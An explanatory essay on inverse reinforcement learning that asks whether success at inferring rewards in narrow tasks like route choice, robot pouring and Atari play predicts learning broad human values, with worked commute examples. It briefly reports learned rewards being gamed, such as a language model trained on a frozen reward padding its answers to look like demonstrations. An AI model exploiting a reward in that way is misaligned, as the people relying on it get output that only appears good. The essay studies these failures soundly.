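# Whether success on narrow demonstration tasks predicts learning broad human values

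## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour, and what counts as narrow or broad

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to make machines work out what people want, so that engineers do not have to write it all down. One of its main techniques, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses records of what people do to infer a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. Researchers have used IRL to predict the routes of taxi drivers and to train robots from human examples. These tasks involve only a small part of what people care about, and researchers disagree about how much success in them reveals about learning human values more broadly.

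### A commute as a decision problem

A woman drives to work each morning. At any moment she is in some state, such as at home, at the junction outside town, on the motorway or at the office. In each state she can choose between actions, such as turning left for the motorway or right for the back road. The motorway sometimes jams, so her actions don't fully determine what happens next. A model of her commute therefore needs the probability of moving from each state to the next under each action. These states, actions and probabilities, together with a reward function such as minus 1 for every minute of driving, form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. If it matters that she slept badly, the modeller has to include her tiredness in the state.

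A policy is a rule for which action a person takes, or how likely she is to take each one, in every state. "Turn right at the junction unless it is snowing" is part of a policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given the rewards and searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The input is a set of demonstrations, which record the states a person was in and the actions she took there.

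*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that most IRL algorithms alternate between two steps. The program adjusts its guess at the reward, then works out the policy that would do best under that guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Algorithms differ in how they adjust the guess. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a situation such as travel time or road type. The program compares its policy's feature totals with those of the driver it is learning from. If its policy covers more motorway miles than the driver did, it lowers the weight on motorway miles.

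A simpler program could copy her without inferring a reward. This is called behaviour cloning, and the program learns to predict the action she took in each recorded state. It has trouble in states that the records don't cover. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. If it has learned only to turn right at a certain intersection, it has no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. If it has inferred that the expert favours higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. Small copying errors also compound, because each one takes the robot into states a little less like the recorded ones, where its next action is likely to be worse.

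*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually needs a model of the environment, or access to the environment for practice, and generally takes more computation than behavioural cloning. The hope is that IRL generalises better, so whether it is worth these extra demands depends largely on how well the inferred reward applies outside the demonstrations.

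### The driver's choice in numbers

Suppose the motorway takes 15 minutes and the back road 20, and she takes the back road. One explanation is reward A, under which she cares only about time and loses 1 point per minute. Another is reward B, under which she also dislikes motorways and loses a further 10 points whenever she uses one.

If she never made mistakes, a single morning would rule A out, because a driver who cared only about time would take the motorway. But people do slip, or feel like a change. An IRL method therefore needs a demonstrator model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces her actions. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. On this assumption people choose better actions exponentially more often, with a fixed amount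 of random error:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available in that state and makes the probabilities add up to one. The sensitivity β sets how strongly differences in reward affect behaviour. Choices are uniformly random at β = 0 and approach perfect rationality as β grows without limit (*Human irrationality*, 2021).

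Under A, with β at 0.2, the back road gets a weight of exp(0.2 × −20), about 0.018, and the motorway gets exp(0.2 × −15), about 0.050, so the back road's share of the total is 0.27. Under B, the motorway's weight drops to exp(0.2 × −25), about 0.007, and the back road's share rises to 0.73.

| | Total reward, back road | Total reward, motorway | Probability of back road | Probability of back road three times running |
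|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A (time only) | −20 | −15 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Reward B (time, and dislikes motorways) | −20 | −25 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Now she takes the back road three mornings in a row. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, which gives the last column. If the two rewards start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.02), or about 0.95, up from 0.73 after one morning and 0.88 after two. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, uses the same method for longer records. It multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions, then compares candidate rewards that start out equally likely.

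The 0.95 depends on the sensitivity, β, and on the list of candidate reward functions, and nobody observed either. At β = 1, a single morning would have put the probability of B above 0.99, while at β = 0 any number of mornings would have left the odds even. The value of 0.2 is also meaningful only once the units of reward are fixed, because only the product of β and the reward enters the formula. If we measured her time cost in seconds and scaled the motorway penalty to match, the same behaviour would require a β of about 0.003. As for the candidates, the calculation compared B only with A, and she may be taking the back road for a reason that neither includes, such as the view of the river.

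On journeys with more than one junction, the Boltzmann formula can be applied either at each junction or to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Applying the formula at each junction gives the third route a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Applying it to whole routes, as they preferred, gives each a probability of one third. The driver in the example makes only one choice, so both methods give the same probabilities for her.

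### Three standards of success

How would anyone know that the inference had worked? Researchers use at least three standards, and a method can meet one while failing another.

The most modest standard for an inferred reward function is that it predicts what the demonstrator will do. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with more than 300,000 states. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.38% for a model that picked the fastest route. This standard is the relevant one for a service that warns drivers about traffic on their likely route.

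A more demanding standard is to perform the task well, which good prediction does not guarantee. A program that perfectly predicted a Boltzmann driver with reward A, and then acted on its predictions, would copy the driver's mistakes and take the slow road on 27% of mornings. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a task partly by its set of acceptable policies, and count a reward as aligned with the task only if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. A reward can fit the demonstrations without meeting this condition. Zhou and Li also prove that when a program learns from only a few representative demonstrations, the policy that is best under the inferred reward can, with high probability, fall far short under the expert's own reward.

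The hardest standard is to recover a reward that remains right when the situation changes, such as when a road opens or a robot with a different body takes over the job. A reward can meet the other two standards and still fail this one, as the commute example shows. Reward C gives −1 per minute and +10 for the river view on the back road, so the back road totals −10 and the motorway −15. The back road is ahead by 5, exactly as under B, so B and C give the same prediction every morning, however many mornings anyone records. They also perform equally well, since a car that plans by either reward takes her down the back road, which is what she wants.

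Then the council opens a bypass that takes 17 minutes, with no motorway and no view. It totals −17 under both B and C, which makes it the best of the three routes under B and the worst under C. A car with the wrong reward will now choose the wrong route for her, though it made no mistakes before the bypass opened. Prediction and performance test a reward only on comparisons that arise in the current task, and different rewards can agree on all of those.

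Ziebart and colleagues point out that once an IRL program's feature totals match the demonstrator's, it performs as well as the demonstrator "regardless of the actual reward weights", provided the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants the task done, but it also means that good performance is weak evidence about the weights.

Other experiments on learned rewards have run into the same problem. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards inferred from people's preferences between behaviours, a method related to IRL. Researchers in that field had mostly judged a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. When McKinney and colleagues used learned rewards to train new policies from scratch on the same task, some of the rewards failed. How badly they failed depended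 on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in the data.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) studied an easier problem than IRL because it trained its programs on the true reward values, which are never available in IRL. In one experiment, set in a small grid world, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise, yet the learned reward still differed significantly from the true one. The paper describes a hypothetical version of this world, containing an object that destroys the goal, in which the same learned reward would lead the agent to that object and earn it nothing.

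### Narrow tasks and broad values

Narrow and broad rewards differ mainly in how much the situation can change while the reward must still apply. A reward that holds "when the situation changes" may have to apply after a new road bypass opens, or after a century has passed.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two extremes of what it could mean for a machine to learn what a person wants. At the ambitious extreme, the machine learns her preferences about very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow, or to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. It might spend months or years on subgoals quite unlike any she would have chosen, because it judged that they served her better in the end. It would also have to settle questions people are unsure about or contradict themselves on, such as how to weigh their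 own welfare against other people's. At the narrow extreme, the machine learns the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without causing new ones. It may correct mistakes she would recognise, but it does not adopt a radically different plan for her own good. Christiano suspected that the narrow approach would achieve more than it first appears to.

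Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes narrow from ambitious value learning by the range of situations a system can handle. In Shah's account, narrow value learning produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain and is not expected to carry over to new situations. Plain imitation qualifies, even if the system has nothing resembling a preference. Ambitious value learning aims to find an explicit function that captures what humans care about, so that a machine better than people at optimising it would make them better off than they could make themselves.

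The two accounts differ somewhat, since Christiano's concerns the kind of goal a machine learns and Shah's concerns the range of situations in which its behaviour makes sense. In both, narrow and ambitious are ends of a spectrum. Shah's example runs from a system that works out which food someone likes, to one that works out their life goals and helps achieve them, to one that behaves well on every possible input. Questions about the commuter can be ordered in a similar way. Whether she avoids motorways is narrow, how much salary she would give up for a shorter drive is broader, and whether her town ought to have a motorway at all, given everyone who would live beside it, is broader still.

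Narrow value learning means learning what people want within one limited task or domain. Broad human values are what people care about across all of life, including situations nobody has yet faced.

Is success at inferring rewards in narrow tasks good evidence that the same methods, scaled up, could learn broad human values? Or does that success depend on features, data, time horizons and assumptions about rationality that engineers can supply for a single task but not for the whole of human life?

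## What engineers supplied in route choice, manipulation and game play

Someone who thinks that narrow successes are good evidence about broad values is relying on an argument along these lines:

1. IRL has recovered usable reward functions in several tasks, including choosing routes, handling objects and playing games.
2. Broad human values differ from the rewards in those tasks in degree, not in kind. They involve more considerations and more situations, but they are the same sort of thing.
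3. More data and computing power close differences of degree.
4. So, with enough data and computing power, IRL could recover broad human values.

Researchers rarely say outright that success on narrow tasks will carry over to learning human values, but some do hope for it. Gleave (2018), in *Scaling inverse reinforcement learning for human-compatible AI*, presented work on video games as part of a larger effort to make AI compatible with what people want. Gleave also acknowledged that classical IRL methods make strong assumptions about human rationality and do not scale to complicated environments.

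### Whether a first step leads to the goal

The oldest objection to this kind of argument applies to AI research in general, not just to IRL. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards a moon landing. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives the more recent examples of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3, which people hailed as first steps towards something much more general.

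The monkey analogy is a problem for premise 3 as well as premise 2. The heights of a treetop and the moon differ, in a sense, only in degree, but the monkey can't climb to the moon because no tree is tall enough. A critic therefore only needs to find something that the narrow method depends on and that is no longer available when the method is applied to broad values. The critic doesn't have to prove that broad values differ in kind from a preference about motorways.

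The reply is that machine learning has often kept improving as researchers added data and computing power. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) calls this "a persistent trend in machine learning", and attributes the slower progress of inverse reinforcement learning largely to the computation needed to solve a whole decision problem repeatedly during training. Later evidence on one of Mitchell's examples also supports the reply. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed videos of robots at work to GPT-6.1 Sol, a much later general-purpose model from the company that made GPT-3. It ranked finished attempts by completeness better than any of the single-camera evaluators built specially for robots.

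Early success on narrow tasks doesn't guarantee later success, but that leaves open whether there is an obstacle to learning broad human values. More data or computing power will close any gap only if it supplies what is missing. This section therefore lists what engineers put in by hand to achieve the early successes.

### Route choice in Google Maps

The Google study is probably the best support for premise 1. The researchers wanted to suggest the route a traveller would most like between any two points in the world, and they describe their work as the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting. The model has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto another stretch. Turns always lead where the map shows, so the program did not have to learn the effects of its actions.

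Google's map already contained the features, such as distance, surface, speed limit, road type and a travel time predicted from past traffic. The demonstrations were 110 million training trips by people using the app's navigation mode, so each driver's destination was known. The average trip covered 9.7 km in 13 minutes, along about 100 stretches of road. Before training, the team removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS or ran unusually long. A loop might be a wrong turn, a search for parking or a drive for pleasure, and removing trips with loops meant the program didn't have to distinguish between these. The team relied on experts with at least five years' experience of curating routing databases to clean the data.

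The team trained its learned rewards starting from a hand-tuned one, which was travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It also constrained them so that no stretch of road could earn a positive reward. Under such a reward, a driver can mind one road less than another but never drives farther for its own sake. In the demonstrator model that did best in tests, drivers choose with some randomness over the next ten steps and follow the single best route after that.

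Under the study's strictest measure, a suggested route is correct only if it matches the driver's exactly. For driving worldwide, the learned reward scored 0.496, compared with 0.428 for the hand-tuned reward and 0.389 for picking the fastest route. An improvement of about 16% over the hand-tuned reward is impressive at that scale, but the hand-tuned penalties had already provided more than a third of the gain over the fastest route. The learned reward's route also differs from the driver's about half the time, and when it does, the two routes share, on average, a little under half of their combined road links.

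Nearly all of the full reward's 360 million parameters are separate numbers for individual links in the road network. A much smaller neural network scores roads by their features. In nine test cities, driving accuracy was 0.427 with the hand-tuned penalties, 0.463 with the neural network, and 0.503 with the neural network and the per-link numbers together. So just over half of the gain came from the per-link numbers, each of which applies to only one place.

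One of those places is a gate in Nottingham. The map wrongly marked the road there as private, although nobody ever closes the gate. The program learned a large positive adjustment for that stretch of road, which spares local drivers a long, narrow detour. But the adjustment corrects a mistake in the map, so it doesn't describe anything a driver values and is no use on any other road.

The team divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Accuracy dropped when they tested one region's reward in other regions. They had considered training in one small area and using the result worldwide, but rejected the idea, partly because of this drop and partly because roads elsewhere would have no per-link numbers.

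It is unclear how much this weakens premise 3. More data did improve the worldwide service, but by covering more roads. The worldwide system is a collection of local rewards, and it is about as accurate in large regions as in small ones. But drivers in Cairo and Cologne may want different things, in which case a reward that fits one city should do worse in the other. The drop in accuracy could mean that the rewards missed something general, or that they correctly learned something local.

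### Plates, almonds and racing cars

A robot arm has no ready-made map or set of 110 million examples to learn from. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) taught a PR2 research robot to place a plate gently in a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. When they wrote a reward for the plate task by hand, the robot was so rough that it cracked a plate. So people guided the robot's arm through each task, 20 times for the plate and 30 for the almonds, and the program inferred a cost function, which is a reward with its sign flipped, from these demonstrations. Each attempt lasted five seconds. The robot learned the effects of its own movements through practice, so here the engineers did not have to supply the dynamics.

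Engineers did supply assumptions about how tasks progress. Many cost functions could explain so few demonstrations, so Finn and colleagues favoured costs that change smoothly and fall steadily over the course of a demonstration. This suits tasks that consist of reaching a target, as they point out, but it would suit something like friendship much less well.

The robot succeeded with the plate every time and with the almonds 84.7% of the time, while an earlier IRL method managed 0% and 10%. The program reached 84.7% by continuing to adjust the cost function while the robot practised with the cup in its new place. The learned cost function carried over less reliably on its own. When Finn and colleagues fixed it and trained a new policy for a new target position, the robot still succeeded with the plate every time, but its success at pouring fell to 34%.

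The difference probably arose because the plate's cost function received the gripper's position relative to the correct slot, so moving the slot changed little. For the almonds, the program had to locate the cup from camera images. Pouring is also the harder task, which could also explain some of the difference, but the reward transferred best where engineers had specified the target. Finn and colleagues note that one can keep the policy and discard the cost function. That is fine for pouring almonds, but the cost function is the part of IRL that was supposed to generalise.

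Video games also lack the convenient measurements. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, worked from screen images. In Atari games these amount to 28,224 numbers at a time, compared with 376 for a challenging simulated humanoid. Their program had only eight demonstrations to learn from, which they made by training an expert program on the game's true score and recording its play. This made the problem easier in one respect, because a program that has learned to maximise a single score fits the assumptions of IRL far better than a person does.

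Tucker and colleagues' best inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) programs played Catcher, a simple game about moving a paddle under falling blocks, about as well as the expert. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the expert scored over 400 points and the IRL programs scored far fewer. The programs learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars. At the time, ordinary reinforcement learning beat humans at 70% of Atari games when it had access to the score. Tucker and colleagues concluded that researchers had much better tools for optimising a known objective than for learning one.

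A year later, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cited these results as showing that IRL fails on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Its own method also required a rough ranking of the demonstrations from worse to better.

### What newer robot reward models still need

Both studies are old for this field, so their failures are weak evidence about what is possible now. Many robot researchers have since turned to large pretrained models. An engineer gives the model a video of a robot and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", and the model returns a score. Liang and colleagues surveyed 114 methods that use pretrained models to judge robots. Most of these methods don't infer a reward from demonstrations as IRL does, but they are a good test of how much of the engineer's input scale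 can replace, since a single model can cover many tasks and many robots. Pretraining now supplies most of the features, but the engineer still specifies the goal in the instruction.

Engineers also have to define success. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 45,000 episodes scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). Their main data source contained only successful demonstrations, so they had to create failures. They cut some videos short and changed the instructions for others, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. When they left these failures out, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

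Lee and colleagues used their larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to it. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, close to the 90% that the robot reached when a person gave the rewards. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. *TOPReward* (2026) uses no reward training. Its reward is the probability that a pretrained video-language model assigns to the instructed task being complete. It still needs the instruction, though, and when Liang and colleagues tested the method, it picked out the most complete of several attempts less often than chance.

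These models have more trouble judging how well a robot acts on the way to its goal. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with people's rankings of the same robot attempts. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% when it was tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl, which the instruction explicitly forbade, and all three models still gave high rewards. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of recorded failures, because robotics researchers mostly collect and publish successes.

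Liang and colleagues doubt that scale alone will fix such problems, because they found that larger models scored much like smaller ones in the same series. Their evidence is limited, since the robot models they compared in this way had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues did get better accuracy from 8 billion than from 4 billion. A more serious worry for premise 3 is that none of the 27 evaluators reliably detected when a robot lost progress it had made. A robot that puts a cup in the wrong place looks much like one that is making progress. A model that learns mostly from successes gets little practice at telling the two apart, and more successful demonstrations may not help.

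The table lists what each system started with. Only the last row clearly concerns quantity, though pretraining suggests that features can also be learned from data. Most of the other rows describe decisions someone made about what the options are, where the task ends or how behaviour relates to what a person wants. To apply the same methods to a whole life, someone would have to make those decisions again or find a way to learn them from data.

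| | Google Maps study | Finn and colleagues | Tucker and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing routes | Placing a plate, pouring almonds | Playing Catcher and Enduro | Scoring short robot tasks |
| States | About 200 million stretches of road | Joint angles, gripper position and speed; for pouring, also points from camera images | Screen images | Video of the whole attempt |
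| Actions | Permitted turns | Motor torques | Game controls | Robot movements, visible only on video |
| Dynamics | Given by the map, with no uncertainty | Learned through practice on the robot | Learned through play | Learned through practice on the robot |
| Features | Travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and others, plus one number per link | Learned from gripper position and speed, with camera points for pouring | Learned from pixels, in some versions after compression | Mostly from a pretrained vision-language model |
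| Goal | Known destination for every trip | Correct slot given for the plate; cup located from images | Implied by the demonstrations | Written instruction and five-point scale |
| Horizon | One trip, about 100 stretches of road on average | 100 time steps, or five seconds | One episode of play | One attempt, at most 70 steps in the real-robot tests |
| Demonstrator model | Some randomness for a set number of steps, then the best route | Cheaper movements exponentially more likely | Better play exponentially more likely; demonstrator trained on the true score | None; demonstrations from the main source count as full successes |
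| Number of demonstrations | 110 million trips | 20 for the plate, 30 for the almonds | 8 | About 45,000 scored episodes, including manufactured failures |

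## Reward features chosen by hand and features that must be learned

Google's researchers could build a reward from speed limits and road surfaces because their map already recorded them. No one has a similar record of everything people care about, so a method for learning broad values must get its features some other way. How serious this problem is depends on what an IRL program does when a feature is missing and whether programs can learn features as well as their weights.

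### Matching feature totals

In symbols, the weighted sum of features that Ziebart and colleagues used is:

R(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + w₂·φ₂(s) + … + w_k·φ_k(s)

Each φ is a feature of the state s, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane, and each w is its weight. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an engineer supplies the features and only the weights are unknown to the program. Their example was motorway driving. Both could drive, but neither felt able to write down exactly how to trade off speed against following distance or staying clear of the kerb.

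Matching the driver's feature totals guarantees good performance here, as it does in Ziebart and colleagues' method, and the match can be approximate. Later steps count for less in these totals. If the absolute values of the driver's weights add up to no more than 1, a policy whose feature totals are within a small distance ε of hers earns a total reward within ε of hers.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals closely match the expert's. It starts a list with an arbitrary policy and finds the feature weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then adds the best policy for those weights to the list and finds new weights under which the expert beats every listed policy by the widest margin. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a margin of more than ε. Some random mixture of the listed policies then matches the expert's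 totals closely enough.

Abbeel and Ng also give a guarantee for features that leave something out. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a leftover, the program falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest leftover in any state. This is reassuring when the omissions are minor, but much less so when the program has no feature for something important. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the program matched the expert's totals.

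An engineer could get rid of the leftover by giving every combination of state and action its own feature, as Abbeel and Ng point out. But then nothing the program learns about one state applies to any other. Google's separate numbers for individual roads have the same problem.

### A missing feature

Suppose the commuter doesn't mind motorways but hates driving near lorries. She loses 1 point per minute and half a point per lorry. Her car's program records minutes and motorway miles but can't count lorries. Her roads happen to have two lorries for every motorway mile.

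| | Minutes | Motorway miles | Lorries | Her reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 15 | 10 | 20 | −25 | −25 |
| Part motorway | 17 | 4 | 8 | −21 | −21 |
| Back road | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Motorway, after the ban | 15 | 10 | 0 | −15 | −25 |
| Part motorway, after the ban | 17 | 4 | 12 | −23 | −21 |
| Back road, after the ban | 20 | 0 | 20 | −30 | −20 |

The program learns a reward of −1 per minute and −1 per motorway mile. The motorway penalty stands in for her dislike of lorries because motorway miles are the closest feature the program can measure. The learned reward predicts her choices as well as her own reward would, so more mornings of data would only increase the program's confidence in it.

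Then the council bans lorries from the motorway at rush hour, and the lorries move to the back road. The learned reward now ranks the three routes in exactly the wrong order. With the sensitivity β at 0.2, it gives the motorway a probability of 0.17, but she takes it on 80% of mornings.

If the program started again with data from after the ban, it would learn a weight of +1 per motorway mile, as if she had come to like motorways, although what she wants hasn't changed.

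In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how a missing feature affected a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Their program learned its reward from comparisons between pairs of attempts, not from demonstrations. A robot trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97% of attempts when the program could observe everything relevant, but in only 4% when the program couldn't observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

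The program had given extra weight to the spoon's distance from the mouth, and to a joint angle and some motor commands that were unrelated to the true reward. Yet a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. So the missing information was needed to learn what counted as feeding someone, but not to do the feeding.

Tien and colleagues found that including every available measurement also causes problems. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the true reward depended only on distance and effort. The program also received joint angles and speeds. It learned a reward that predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly, but the arm trained on that reward folded itself up and spun, because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. It reached the target in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained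 on the true reward. The arm performed worse as the number of irrelevant features increased.

An engineer who understands a task can usually avoid both mistakes. To choose reward features for a whole life, someone would have to know what is relevant before the program had learned what people want.

### Learning features from data

One way around the problem is to give a deep neural network the raw state instead of a list of hand-chosen features. For a robot arm, this might be 27 numbers giving the positions of its joints and the objects around it. The network learns from demonstrations to turn these numbers into a reward, and any features it uses are hidden in its layers.

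The drawback of learning features from demonstrations is that many different rewards will fit the same demonstrations. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) imagine a person showing a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop. She may want the cup kept away from the laptop, but the robot could equally conclude that she wants it upright, or that she likes curved paths. Ruling out these other interpretations would take many varied demonstrations.

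Their earlier paper, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), proposed asking people directly about the missing feature. The robot starts with a few known features. If someone pushes its arm in a way that no weighting of those features makes likely, its estimate of the sensitivity β drops, and it asks for help.

She then gives the robot some "feature traces". For the laptop, she moves the arm from directly above it to a comfortable distance away, several times and in different directions. Closeness to the laptop falls all along each trace, so a trace of 30 recorded states provides 435 comparisons between pairs of states. A small network learns from these comparisons to score any position for closeness. The robot adds the new feature to its list and uses the original push to work out the feature's weight.

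Bobu and colleagues compared this with a deep network that learned from demonstrations, in three tasks that each had one missing feature. With up to ten traces or demonstrations, rewards built on traces were always closer to the true reward. Their error also fell steadily with more traces, whereas the deep network's did not fall steadily with more demonstrations. Ten demonstrations is very few for a deep network, and Bobu and colleagues accept that its disadvantage might disappear with more. The result is therefore good evidence about what a robot can learn from a small amount of human teaching, but weaker evidence about what it can learn from large amounts of data.

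Twelve volunteers with technical backgrounds also taught usable features in a simulator, but the researchers had told them which features to teach. Someone who dislikes how a robot moves may not know why, and Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as a feature that people might not know how to demonstrate. It is even harder to see how moving a robot arm could demonstrate a change from more fairness to less.

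The robot also would not always detect when it needed to ask. The commuter's program explained her choices perfectly until the ban, so a check on β before then, when the mistake was still easy to correct, would have found nothing wrong.

### Borrowing concepts from pretrained models

Newer robot reward models get most of their features from pretraining, and researchers have also begun using language models to supply features for inverse reinforcement learning. The method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) starts with demonstrations and an incomplete feature set. A language model proposes features that might be missing, and the program checks whether a reward that includes them explains the demonstrations. The method recovered missing features and produced robot movements closer to what users wanted than several alternatives did.

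*Masked IRL* (2025) instead trains the reward model to ignore irrelevant features. GPT-4o reads an instruction and a description of the robot's surroundings, then marks which measurements matter. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the entire reward as code and revise it until it fitted expert demonstrations. Engineers can read and check the code. The method learned accurate rewards for simulated robots and for tasks on an Android phone.

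The same idea works for rewards on text. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) described each answer from a language model by only eight features, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A program then learned to tell demonstration answers from the model's own, and rewarded the model for answers that looked like demonstrations. GPT-5.1, rather than people, wrote the main set of demonstrations, with one version for adults and one for children.

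The method improved a small model that had already learned to copy the same demonstrations. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred its answers to the original model's in 85.8% of decided comparisons, up from 79.0% after copying alone. But the improvement depended on updating the reward throughout training. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the reward, the average answer grew from 574 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,480, because the program had learned that longer answers looked more like demonstrations. The frozen reward eventually scored the model's rambling answers above the demonstrations, and the judge preferred the model's answers in only 58.1% of decided comparisons.

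With only eight features, the problem was quick to find by reading the weights, but the reward can't depend on anything else. Two of the eight, helpfulness and harmlessness, are value judgements that a pretrained model made. The IRL program learned how those judgements relate to good answers, but it didn't have to learn what harm is.

### Whether a machine groups things as people do

A borrowed concept helps only if the model's version of it resembles the human one. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much this resemblance matters. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a cheat day after a month of hard exercise. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten values: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty,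 effect on popularity, and effect on social status. Other people rated how similar each pair of actions was.

Wynn and colleagues then collected similarity scores for the same pairs from a range of language models. A table of such scores can serve as a kernel, which lets a program predict the rating of one action from the ratings of similar ones. If the program has learned that stealing a quarter is bad, a good table will help it predict that refusing to pay a taxi driver is bad too. The program learned from 25 of the actions, receiving a rating each time it chose one, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

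Programs with more human-like tables generally chose better among the unseen actions. The correlation between human-likeness and average rating was 0.63 for morality and 0.61 for integrity, though only 0.23 for enjoyability. For difficulty, being more human-like had no reliable benefit on unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

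A human-like table might help with learning anything, not values in particular. To check this, Wynn and colleagues built a table that treated actions as similar when their descriptions were of similar length. With this table, the program averaged 52 for morality on unseen actions, and 438 of its 1,000 choices were actions that people had rated below 50. With the human table, it averaged 71 and made 18 such choices.

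Wynn and colleagues also tried rewarding the program for the length of the description. As expected, the length table did better during practice, but on unseen actions it scored 44 to the human table's 48. They attribute this to how the actions happened to be divided, and report that the length table usually did at least as well in further runs. The control shows clearly that the wrong concepts make values hard to learn, but it is weaker evidence on whether human-like concepts give any special help with values.

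The similarity tables contain no information about which actions are good, so it is impressive that the program learned so much from ratings of 25 actions. But it received those ratings directly and didn't have to infer them from behaviour. It also learned each of the ten values separately, so even if it has mastered honesty and compassion, it hasn't learned how to weigh them when they conflict, such as when deciding what to tell a friend about her terrible novel.

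### When the person's picture is simpler than the machine's

A machine can also infer the wrong preference when it has information that the person lacks. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes for fast food. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program with an accurate map infers from her choice that she prefers fast food.

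Rane and colleagues call Alice's simplified picture of the city a construal. People simplify because planning takes effort, and simplifying usually does no harm. Standard IRL assumes people plan with the full and correct picture, so it treats the effects of a simplification as evidence about what they want.

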